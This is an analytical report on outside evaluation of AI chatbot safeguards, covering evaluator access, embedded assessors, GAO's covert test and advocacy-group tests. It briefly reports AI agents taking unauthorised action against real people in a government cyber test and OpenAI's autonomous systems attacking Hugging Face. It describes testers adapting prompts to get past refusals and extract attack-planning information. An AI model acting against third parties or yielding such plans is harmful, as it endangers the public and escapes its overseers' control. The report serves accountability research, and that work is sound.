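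AISI turns some filters off to find out what models can do before their public release. This carries risks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 cyber test in which AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. To get evidence about the deployed platform, AISI would have to repeat the December task with the production safeguards on, let testers adapt to refusals, and record which layer stopped each attempt and how many runs still reached the goal.

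## Access, independence and the right to publish

Most of the evidence an outside evaluator needs is on the company's servers. Anyone can open an account and type prompts, but an evaluator who wants to see more than the replies has to reach an agreement with the company. That agreement usually also determines who pays, who chooses the questions and what the evaluator may publish.

### Levels of access

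| Access | What the evaluator can verify | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | That the public product gave a certain reply on a certain day | Which layer acted, and what other users experience |
| Developer interface | How often the model and its attached filters fail over thousands of prompts | Safeguards that exist only in the consumer app, such as age prediction |
| Modified versions, with single safeguards off or filter scores visible | What each layer adds, and the joint miss rate of the layers under test | How staff handle flagged accounts |
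| Internal documents and interviews | Whether the company's evidence supports its public claims | Whether the company handed over everything relevant |
| Embedded staff with a fixed scope | Training records, monitoring and logs on the agreed subject | Everything outside that subject |
| Employee-like access | Problems that the evaluator did not know to ask about | Whatever the company still withholds |

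The order is only rough, since someone who reviews documents may never use the model. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains why the company sometimes prefers such reviews. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI retrained them to see how dangerous a malicious user could make them. Few organisations outside the big AI companies could repeat that experiment, so outsiders reviewed the methods and results instead, and their comments changed the final procedure.

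Document review can also reveal how a public statement differs from the internal one. In a public report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR also read, was less definite. It gave a central estimate of slightly less than two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. The public statement was defensible, but it didn't show readers how close the estimate was to two or that the true figure might be higher. A company could leave out the same kind of uncertainty when it describes a miss rate.

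Prompting a model cannot replace this kind of access. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself, such as whether a company's monitors cover all deployments and how the company responds to worrying behaviour. Apollo focuses mainly on models that act against their developers, but the point also applies to account enforcement on a chatbot. A tester may learn that the company closed one account, but not whether anyone read the flagged chats or how many similar accounts stayed open.

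### Government testers in 2025

AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had unusually deep access to safeguards in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic shared safeguard prototypes, models without guardrails, internal policies and monitoring tools, and both companies described the work that September.

CAISI found weaknesses that could have let an attacker take over a user's session in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. OpenAI reported fixing them within one business day. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on its safeguards against biological misuse. The two institutes also found several ways past Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, one of which led the company to restructure its safeguards instead of fixing only that flaw.

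This is good evidence that inside access helps companies repair their platforms. It is weaker evidence of how safe the repaired platforms were, because the companies' accounts list flaws and fixes but not how often harmful requests got past all the layers.

An access agreement has to cover what the model may do during a test as well as what the evaluator may see, as the incident in AISI's July 2026 cyber test showed. It should state which outside systems the model may contact, who watches it, who can stop the test and who warns the people affected. In August, METR (2026) said that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

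### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside evaluators "employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on September 12. His promise followed revelations that OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

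Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving such access to METR. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that METR's six-member team uses company hardware and office space and has nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face and others.

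OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

| Evaluator | Subject | Notable term |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments | Anthropic can't veto the conclusions but can redact evidence |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
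| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

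OpenAI's arrangements fall well short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not pre-approved. Talking to employees matters because, in Von Arx's words, they "help you find your blind spots".

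OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

The choice of subjects is a bigger limitation for anyone who wants to know whether ChatGPT would stop a user planning an attack, because none of the four assessments tests this. OpenAI says the first round focuses on "models during training and internal use" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). METR's reviews at Anthropic have likewise dealt with misaligned models and automated research. The deepest access so far therefore reveals little about refusals, filters and suspensions in consumer products.

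The closest parallels are two exercises on METR's list of publications. In one, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In the other, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities. These systems monitor the companies' own agents, not their customers, but the results suggest that a few weeks of similar work on a chatbot's account monitoring would be worthwhile.

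### Money, ties and the choice of questions

Under Anthropic's criteria, an independent evaluator cannot own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment for a recent eleven-week assessment at Anthropic but received free tokens to use the company's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026, which puts it in a good position to turn down fees. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment.

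In 2025 OpenAI offered to pay all its outside assessors, some of whom declined payment. The company said that no payment ever depended on the results. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down.

An evaluator that refuses payment from AI companies can still have other ties to them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) says flatly that it is not. The essay quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

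Gyges also considers METR too small for the task. The eleven-week assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, or about half a year of one person's work. That may be enough to answer one well-defined question, as METR tried to do, but not to supervise a large company continuously.

METR relied on Anthropic for access but still published an unfavorable review of its work, which partly answers the concern that evaluators depend too much on the companies they assess. The review, published in May 2026, examined Anthropic's argument that its models posed little catastrophic risk through automated research. METR found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion, and expected the company to revise the public version (METR, 2026).

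Gyges's remaining objection, which is harder to answer, is that a bank supervisor's authority comes from law, whereas METR's comes from an agreement with the company it examines. An evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, even if unpaid.

The company also influences what evaluators investigate. OpenAI chose the training run that METR will examine. It must approve the Transluce staff who take part, and it decides whether to grant their requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, so readers can at least see what it wanted to examine.

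Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer. This would suit platform safeguards well, because a claim such as "we suspend users who plan violence" is specific enough to test. Apollo also warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions.

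### What evaluators may publish

Contract excerpts that OpenAI released in November 2025 come close to giving the company a veto over publication. Evaluators must submit their work for written approval before publishing any of it, and the outputs of unreleased models are confidential. The terms of the agreement are also confidential, so an evaluator bound by them could not have told readers why a result was missing. OpenAI says it checks the work for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Several evaluators have published reports after such a check, including METR on GPT-5.

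The 2026 terms are better on this point. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as essential to the agreement. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

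Transluce controls the text of its report, subject to redactions, and can disclose whether the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. The ban on publishing results from internal-only models is stricter because it covers findings as well as the evidence behind them. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will still receive the complete report, and Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to it.

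OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A short delay is sensible when a report would show attackers a working method. Without a deadline, though, a company could use slow repairs to hold back an embarrassing result. A fixed deadline would prevent this, and if the company missed it, the evaluator could publish the result without the dangerous details.

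Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that METR's reports on Anthropic are not subject to a veto. But redactions can still remove most of what readers need to check them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it used to. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

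METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions, along with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But it says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers know what METR concluded and that it was uncertain, but can't judge whether they would have interpreted the evidence differently.

Not all redactions are this damaging. METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models in October 2025 and found the redactions justified on balance. Access to the full text is useful partly because it lets an evaluator tell readers whether the redactions are reasonable.

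Ajeya Cotra objects to relying on such judgements at all. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that the field has no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that it can't develop safety standards from opaque opinions. Her argument is weaker for platform safeguards, because evaluators already know how to measure a miss rate or the time to suspension, but this also gives companies less excuse for withholding those figures.

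### Reasons for the limits

Anthropic says it does not publish everything because some information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. It described its redactions to METR's November report as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Concern about helping competitors is reasonable for information about how a company trains its models, but less convincing for information about safeguards. A company could disclose how many harmful replies a test account received before suspension without revealing its training methods.

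Security is a more serious concern, because attackers target evaluators too. In March 2026, attackers stole one of METR's keys for using public models. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near-misses and increased its security spending.

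Evaluators can reduce the risk of leaks without giving up access. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Evaluators can also work on the company's own devices, as Transluce will do, so that sensitive files need not leave the company.

User privacy is the strongest reason to limit access to account monitoring, because the evidence is other people's conversations. Evaluators can avoid much of this problem by using their own test accounts. For real traffic, a company can remove identifying details first, as OpenAI did when it tested GPT-5.5 on recent conversations. Measuring how many abusers the company missed is harder, because someone has to read a sample of chats that monitoring didn't flag. The evaluator could choose the sample, have company staff label the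 chats, and check some of the labels on site.

Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that a good evaluation depends on evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

### Legal duties and voluntary promises

Nearly all the access described so far is voluntary. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is binding, but it mainly requires disclosure and does not oblige developers to hire outside evaluators. Large developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report to what extent outside evaluators were involved.

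SB 53 also covers only extreme events. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident of certain kinds that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so the killings in Tumbler Ridge would not have counted.

The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, but does not require outsiders to do the testing. The voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

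Signatories to the code's safety chapter promise to have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test such models. They are exempt if the model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if they searched early but could not find qualified evaluators. The second exception could matter if many companies compete for the same few organisations. METR already works at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

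In September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. One of them, as Anthropic describes it, is to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz finds it plausible that OpenAI's four agreements satisfy the Accord even though they fall short of Altman's promise. If so, a company can keep this commitment without letting anyone test whether its chatbot's layered safeguards work together.

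## The US Government Accountability Office's covert test of four chatbots

In spring 2026, GAO tested whether chatbots would stop a customer from planning an attack. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI have deep access, but they are not examining this question. GAO's investigators posed as members of the public, using accounts anyone could open, and asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help. Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, had requested the report, numbered GAO-27-108814. GAO dated it October 16, 2026, and released it on November 18.

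The investigators' prompts triggered safeguards on all four platforms, yet each platform provided information that GAO judged sufficient to plan and carry out an attack. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), a background note from the month the audit began, had already warned that no current generative AI system is immune to misuse. The test was therefore more informative about how much effort misuse takes than about whether it is possible.

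### Design

GAO tested the four most used platforms as of April 2026, which it labelled A to D in the published results. After talking to experts, it chose two scenarios. One involved an explosive device meant to cause mass casualties, and the other an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. GAO randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario, so it couldn't pick the scenario each platform would handle worst. Because each platform was tested on only one scenario, the results don't show how it would have handled the other.

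*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the procedure in more detail. The investigators used individual accounts and undercover identities to pose as ordinary people who knew little about AI. They began on free plans and later bought consumer subscriptions to Claude, Gemini and Grok for higher usage limits. Each test was to stop as soon as the chatbot gave information that might be usable in an attack, or when 24 working hours had passed.

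The first prompts came from published work by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (the US standards agency), the nonprofit research organisation MITRE and academic researchers, and failed on all four platforms. The investigators then improvised, adjusting their follow-up questions to each platform's answers, and succeeded on all four. GAO did not publish the techniques they used, which it describes as common ways of bypassing safeguards.

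If GAO had stopped after the prewritten prompts, it would have reported that all four platforms passed. But the same testers got the opposite result when they adapted their approach, with the same goals and the same products.

Because the investigators stopped at the first success, the test measured how long success took, not how often it would happen. Success took less than 12 hours on every platform. These are presumably working hours, like the 24-hour limit, so a test could have lasted more than one day. GAO adds that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

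Clymer and colleagues' method for estimating risk uses times like these, but it also requires knowing how long the same people would take with an unprotected model. The safeguards barely slowed the investigators down if they would have needed ten hours without them. But if the work would have taken only ten minutes, the safeguards may have delayed them by most of a working day, which might be enough to discourage some people.

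### Results

All four plans included a method and specific locations, but they varied in their detail on timing. Two platforms suggested an exact date and time, a third suggested only a season, and the results table lists no timing for the fourth. GAO still said it could verify, for all four, that the information was sufficient to plan and execute an attack.

The table is less helpful on the safeguards. One row covers whether a platform denied requests, removed information or suspended the account, and the answer is again yes for all four. Because the row combines these very different responses, readers can't tell whether any platform's second layer caught something its first had missed.

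Brinsa reports that one company suspended the covert account after testing had ended, and two others deleted parts of the chat history the day after testing. GAO could not determine whether safeguards or errors caused the deletions. If the suspension was a reaction to the planning, that company's monitoring detected the problem, but too late to stop the investigators from getting what they wanted.

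### Verification and the meaning of "viable"

GAO checked the chatbots' answers more thoroughly than most chatbot tests do, since most rely on a language model or a human rater to decide whether a reply is harmful. The investigators consulted the commander of a fire department's bomb squad and a director at an association of electric companies. They also checked whether the suggested supplies were available and whether buying them would trigger reporting requirements, and they visited suggested locations. They did not build a device, and for reasons of safety and time they did not test every step.

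*Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that the investigators found mistakes in the chatbots' plans. In one case the roads were in the wrong places, and in another, high walls would have made it difficult to see the targets. Such mistakes could have misled someone who relied on the chatbot alone, but an attacker could find them as the investigators did, by checking the plans against the real world. The plans needed further work, but the errors don't show that they were useless.

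How serious the test results are depends on what "viable" means. According to Brinsa, GAO counts information as viable if the person who has it could probably carry out a plan based on it. That means the person could attempt an attack, but its success would also depend on things such as weather, traffic and the police.

The title of GAO's report refers to "viable attack plans", a stronger claim than the phrase that begins its summary, "feasible information that could assist a malicious actor". The summary's phrase fits the evidence better, because the investigators left some steps untested and had to assemble at least some of the material from long exchanges. Whether the information is feasible also depends on who is using it. A bomb squad commander can say whether instructions are correct, but may find it harder to judge whether a beginner could follow them.

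### The companies' replies

GAO interviewed officials from all four companies and printed their letters as appendices, which range from one page (SpaceXAI, which runs Grok) to six (Anthropic).

| Company | Main points of its reply | What the reply leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Takes the finding seriously and accepts that a determined tester can get harmful content, but can't verify GAO's findings | What records it would need to verify them |
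| Google | GAO tested earlier models, and Google continues to improve them | Whether the same approach would work on the newer ones |
| OpenAI | Welcomes the chance to respond and acknowledges that work remains | Whether the answers it considers acceptable added up to a plan |
| SpaceXAI | Works to improve safety with each model release | Whether it accepts or disputes the result |

Anthropic can believe that such failures happen without being able to confirm this one, so its position is more consistent than it may look. *Washington just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror attacks* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that GAO's report also cites a June statement in which Anthropic said that every safeguard used in the industry is vulnerable to jailbreaks.

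All four companies told GAO that they continually test their systems and have multiple layers of security to catch wrongdoing, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). They also said they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring. The test bears directly on the claim about layered security because it used the consumer products, so investigators also had to get past account monitoring and suspension, which they would not have faced in the laboratory studies of layered safeguards. The layers caught some requests on every platform but did not keep a persistent user from getting the information.

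Kevin Walsh, GAO's director of IT and cybersecurity audits, told reporters that the companies had given assurances of ongoing research, but he repeated GAO's view that the technology "in its current state" can be dangerous and that its misuse is a growing risk. That wording goes slightly beyond the evidence, which dates from the spring. The companies' answer has the same weakness, because saying that a model has improved doesn't show that the investigators would now fail. Brinsa likewise notes that promises are no substitute for repeating the test.

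OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra suggests that its models have become harder to misuse, but OpenAI measured the reported improvement on severe violence using a fixed set of attacks. GAO's fixed prompts also failed before the investigators adapted their approach. Only another adaptive test could show how much longer the task would take now.

### What GAO shared with the companies

ABC News reports that GAO shared its findings with the companies on request. "Findings" could mean anything from a summary of the result to the full transcripts. A company could comment on the conclusion from a summary, but it would need the transcripts to look up which layer acted on each request and why the others did not.

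In its letter, Anthropic said it could not verify the findings, which suggests that it lacked the transcripts or could not match them to its own logs. OpenAI counted individual replies in its letter, so it must have had a record of them, either from GAO or from its own systems. The companies may have had different information simply because they asked for different things.

It is unclear exactly when the companies learned of GAO's test. Because the test was covert, they presumably learned of it after it ended. They must have known enough to write their letters before GAO completed the report on October 16, about a month before the public saw it. GAO could have told them at any point in the several months between. The date matters because the companies claim to have improved their safeguards since the spring. If they received the details in May, they may have made some of the changes to fix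 the weaknesses GAO found. If they received them in October, the changes were probably routine updates, which may or may not have fixed the same weaknesses.

### Three replies out of 325

According to Brinsa, OpenAI said in its letter that it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and found that three, or 0.9%, fell short of its current policy expectations. Brinsa treats the 325 responses as replies from GAO's test. If so, OpenAI found almost every answer acceptable in an exchange that GAO considered a failure of the platform's safeguards.

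Both findings can be right, partly because OpenAI counted individual replies while GAO judged the result of whole conversations. The 0.9% also depends on how often the platform refused, because a refusal counts as an acceptable response. Each refused retry adds to the total without undoing any earlier mistake. With another 325 refusals, the share would have fallen below 0.5%, but the investigators would have obtained the same information.

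OpenAI and GAO also applied different standards. OpenAI assessed whether each reply complied with its policies, while GAO assessed whether the reply gave enough information for someone to act on. OpenAI used its current policy, which may differ from the one in force when ChatGPT wrote the replies.

The count doesn't show where the useful information was. If it was mainly in the three bad replies, the filters missed three answers that OpenAI says should not have gone out, and better filters might have prevented the failure. If it was spread across the other 322, no filter that judges one reply at a time under the same policy would have helped, and OpenAI would need better monitoring of whole conversations or a stricter policy.

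OpenAI could answer this by comparing the three replies with the information GAO relied on. Until someone makes that comparison, the 0.9% figure doesn't show that ChatGPT is safe or that GAO exaggerated. It also isn't ChatGPT's general failure rate, because the replies came from people deliberately trying to defeat its safeguards.

### Did the safeguards fail?

Much of the public argument has been about the word "failed." The Stochastic Parrot's *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans. The Coverage Split Over the Word "Failed"* (2026), from a machine-run site that compares news coverage, looked at how 11 outlets described the test. In the report's own wording, the prompts triggered the safeguards and the investigators circumvented them. Walsh said more bluntly, "We got the nefarious information that we were after," and concluded that "in this case, those safeguards didn't work" (quoted in Lichtenberg).

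Both descriptions are accurate, but one applies to a single filter and the other to the whole platform. A filter that blocks a request has worked on that request, but if the user rephrases it and gets the answer, the platform has still failed to prevent what the filter was meant to prevent. Dille (2026) writes in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* that the guardrails failed "to prevent federal investigators from developing detailed plans", which is a fair description of the result. An attacker would also try to get around the safeguards, so "circumvented" is not a milder finding, even if it may sound like one.

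Saying that AI safeguards failed is misleading without Walsh's qualification, "in this case". All four chatbots refused the first prompts in this test, but someone who reads only that safeguards failed might conclude that they never work or that anyone can get a plan by asking. Headlines can also mislead without the word "failed". FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) omits the refusals, and Lichtenberg's headline, in which Washington catches chatbots "planning terror attacks", wrongly implies that the chatbots came up with the idea.

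Layered safeguards are meant to keep the user from getting a harmful answer, and by that measure all four platforms failed the one test GAO gave them. Their safeguards did activate, which is better than never refusing, but companies can mislead by pointing this out.

### What one test per platform can show

ABC News reports that the investigators ran the experiment once with each platform, and Walsh said the testing was not "a statistically significant sample". One success in one session is nearly worthless as an estimate of how often such a session would succeed, because at 95% confidence it is compatible with any rate above 5%.

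The investigators succeeded on all four platforms, so it is unlikely that all four usually withstood this kind of effort in spring 2026. If the tests were independent and investigators like these had a 10% chance of success on each platform, they would succeed on all four about once in 10,000 tries. With a 50% chance on each, they would do so about 6% of the time. One of the platforms might still have usually withstood such efforts, and what the team learned on the first platform may have helped it on the others.

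GAO withheld specific results and model information to prevent misuse, and it won't say which chatbot produced which plan. This limits what customers and policymakers can do with the results. Withholding the methods is clearly justified, but the case for withholding company names and model versions is weaker, because a name alone does not tell an attacker how to repeat the test. Anonymity discourages readers from ranking four products from one session each, which they would almost certainly have done, but it also means no company has to answer for its own result.

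In their defence, OpenAI told ABC that the testing "took place months ago on an older version of ChatGPT", and Google also pointed to earlier models. The results therefore shouldn't be treated as a description of the platforms in December 2026, but this is a poor reason to dismiss them. GAO tested the versions available to the public at the time, with the safeguards that the companies then considered good enough. Companies replace their models so often that the same objection will apply to any covert test that takes months to verify and publish.

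It is also unclear how well the investigators represent people who might misuse a chatbot. They posed as people who knew little about AI, but they had studied published research on attacking language models and had up to 24 paid working hours for each platform. An actual beginner might have given up after the first refusals, while a determined attacker could work for weeks, open new accounts and get advice from others. The test gives a reasonable picture of a persistent person with some preparation.

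The test's biggest gap is that it did not compare the chatbots with ordinary web search. GAO says that the information "wasn't new" but that the platforms turned it into viable plans within hours, "rather than weeks or months". The investigators timed themselves with a chatbot but did not give the same task to a similar group with only a search engine, so the test did not measure the time saved. The claim is plausible, since chatbots are good at gathering and organising scattered information. But if people with a search engine needed only two days, the added danger would be much smaller than GAO suggests, even though the safeguards would have failed just as clearly.

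### The planned Senate hearings

GAO set out to describe how people can misuse commercially available AI and made no recommendations, so any response is up to Congress and the companies. Mascaro reports that Hassan is due to become chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee in January 2027 and that one of her first hearings will cover AI risks and ways to improve safety.

Hassan argues that the threat "is no longer theoretical" and that without action by Congress, a major attack planned with AI is a matter of time. GAO's test supports this only in part, by showing that people could get the information. The testers did not intend to use it, and the test does not estimate how many people would. Actual cases are better evidence of a real threat. ABC News reports that, according to authorities, gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings. It also cites an AI company's September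 disclosure that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model's help.

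## Tests by advocacy groups, journalists and security firms

Unlike GAO, advocacy groups, journalists and security firms usually send hundreds or thousands of prompts and publish a percentage, which then appears in headlines. They also name the company behind each result. But the percentages depend so heavily on each test's design that the same chatbot can rank near the bottom in one test and near the top in another.

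### Ten chatbots and a violent teenager

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit watchdog, tested ten chatbots with CNN in late 2025 and published the results on March 11, 2026. The researchers used two accounts for 13-year-olds, one in the US and one in Ireland, and collected more than 700 responses, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* (2026).

Many of the questions were alarming only because of what the user had said earlier. In one conversation, the user expressed hatred of women and an interest in a misogynist killer, then asked for a map of a school and where to buy a gun nearby. The test therefore measured whether a chatbot would connect a practical question with earlier hints, not whether its answers together formed a workable plan, which GAO tried to measure.

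On average, the chatbots helped in three-quarters of cases and discouraged violence in 12%, according to the Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*. The rates varied widely between chatbots. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* gives an assistance rate of 100% for Perplexity and 97% for Meta AI, while ChatGPT helped in 61% of cases. Claude discouraged violence in 76% of responses. If every chatbot gave the same number of responses, Claude accounts for 7.6 of the 12 percentage points, and the other nine discouraged violence about 5% of the time on average.

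The Irish Examiner describes Claude and Snapchat's My AI as having "persistently refused". GMA News' *'Happy (and safe) shooting!'* reports more precisely that they were the only two that refused in more than half of their responses, so they may still have answered many requests.

Gizmodo found the results eye-opening but limited in "scope and statistical rigor". With about 70 responses per chatbot, ChatGPT's 61% has a margin of error of at least 11 percentage points, and probably more, because responses from the same conversation are not independent. The scores are too imprecise to rank chatbots with similar results, but the gap between Perplexity and Claude is far too large to be due to chance.

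The Irish Examiner prints replies from three companies. Meta accepted the finding and said it "took immediate steps to fix the issue identified". Google disputed its relevance, saying that CCDH had tested an older model that no longer powers Gemini and that Gemini had answered some prompts properly. OpenAI called the method "flawed and misleading" and said it had since strengthened its safeguards. None of the three denied that its chatbot had written the responses CCDH reported.

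Nobody appears to have repeated CCDH's test on the newer models. GAO's test, which included three of the same chatbots, comes closest. CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, said that Claude's performance showed the technology to prevent this harm exists. His conclusion was fair for the prompts CCDH used, but GAO's investigators later got harmful information from Claude too by adapting their questions.

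### Crisis support in ChatGPT for Teens

Common Sense Media, a US group that advocates sensible use of digital media, published a much more detailed test of a single product, ChatGPT, in October 2026. Its Youth AI Safety Institute sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts, about half before OpenAI launched the teen version on August 18 and half after. The institute used accounts with stated ages from 13 to 17, mostly with default settings. Some were free and some paid, and some were linked to a parent's account.

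The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) rates the product an "Unacceptable Risk", the worst of five levels. ChatGPT's main safety failures were in directing teenagers to sources of help. It generally refused to provide self-harm methods or restrictive eating plans, and it refused sexual roleplay.

Three psychiatrists decided in advance which of 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource, and chose 201. Testers then checked what each reply contained:

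| The reply included | Before the teen version | After |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A referral to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| A hotline, a professional or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The institute's headline result, that ChatGPT missed more than one in four crisis referrals, comes from the third row. For the same replies, a tester who required a hotline would have reported a 77% failure rate, and one who accepted a trusted adult would have reported 6%.

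The drop from 77% to 74% could easily be chance. The drop in replies with a hotline is harder to explain by chance, and it was concentrated in a few subjects. The share of replies with a hotline fell from 63% to 3% on depression but rose from 4% to 58% on substance use. The institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen settings may not be the cause. It also did not calculate how often its graders agreed.

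Fried (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says*, reports OpenAI's reply that its own, larger-scale data show an increase in hotlines displayed to users under 18. Both sides could be right, because OpenAI's count could rise if ChatGPT showed more hotlines to teenagers who didn't need them. The institute also found signs of excessive referral, with ChatGPT offering a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 ADHD prompts that the experts thought needed none. To contradict the institute, OpenAI would have to publish the share of teenagers in crisis who saw a hotline before and after the launch.

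### The missing parental alerts

The institute also tested parental alerts, a layer that few outsiders have examined. OpenAI promises to alert a linked parent when a teenager's chats suggest a serious risk. To find out what triggers an alert, testers created more than a dozen new accounts and linked each to a parent account. Posing as four invented teenagers, they talked explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for anywhere from under five minutes to an hour. No parent account received an alert.

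Accounts that testers had used for weeks did produce alerts, but only four. Before the launch, an account that sent 541 prompts calling for a crisis resource triggered two, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after it. After the launch, another account sent 251 such prompts and triggered two, both within an hour. The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is.

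When OpenAI reviewed a draft, it offered a different explanation, saying that alerts start working only about three hours after a parent and teenager link their accounts. It later added this requirement to its help page. The institute checked its new accounts, found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and kept its conclusion.

This is the strongest of the company replies, because a linking delay would produce much the same pattern, with alerts from old accounts but none from new ones. Such a delay would also matter little to most families after the first day. How much the test shows depends on how many of the new accounts had been linked long enough for alerts to work, and the institute doesn't give the number. If there were six, and none produced an alert, then at most 39% of such conversations lead to one, at 95% confidence. If there were only two,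 the limit is 78%, which is too high to be of much use.

This objection doesn't rule out the evidence from the older accounts. The linking period might explain the alert that came three hours late, but it can't explain the one that came three days late.

According to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), OpenAI said publicly that most of the testing "may have" finished before parental controls were active, "making their findings inaccurate". But the delay affects only the parental controls, not whether ChatGPT named a hotline.

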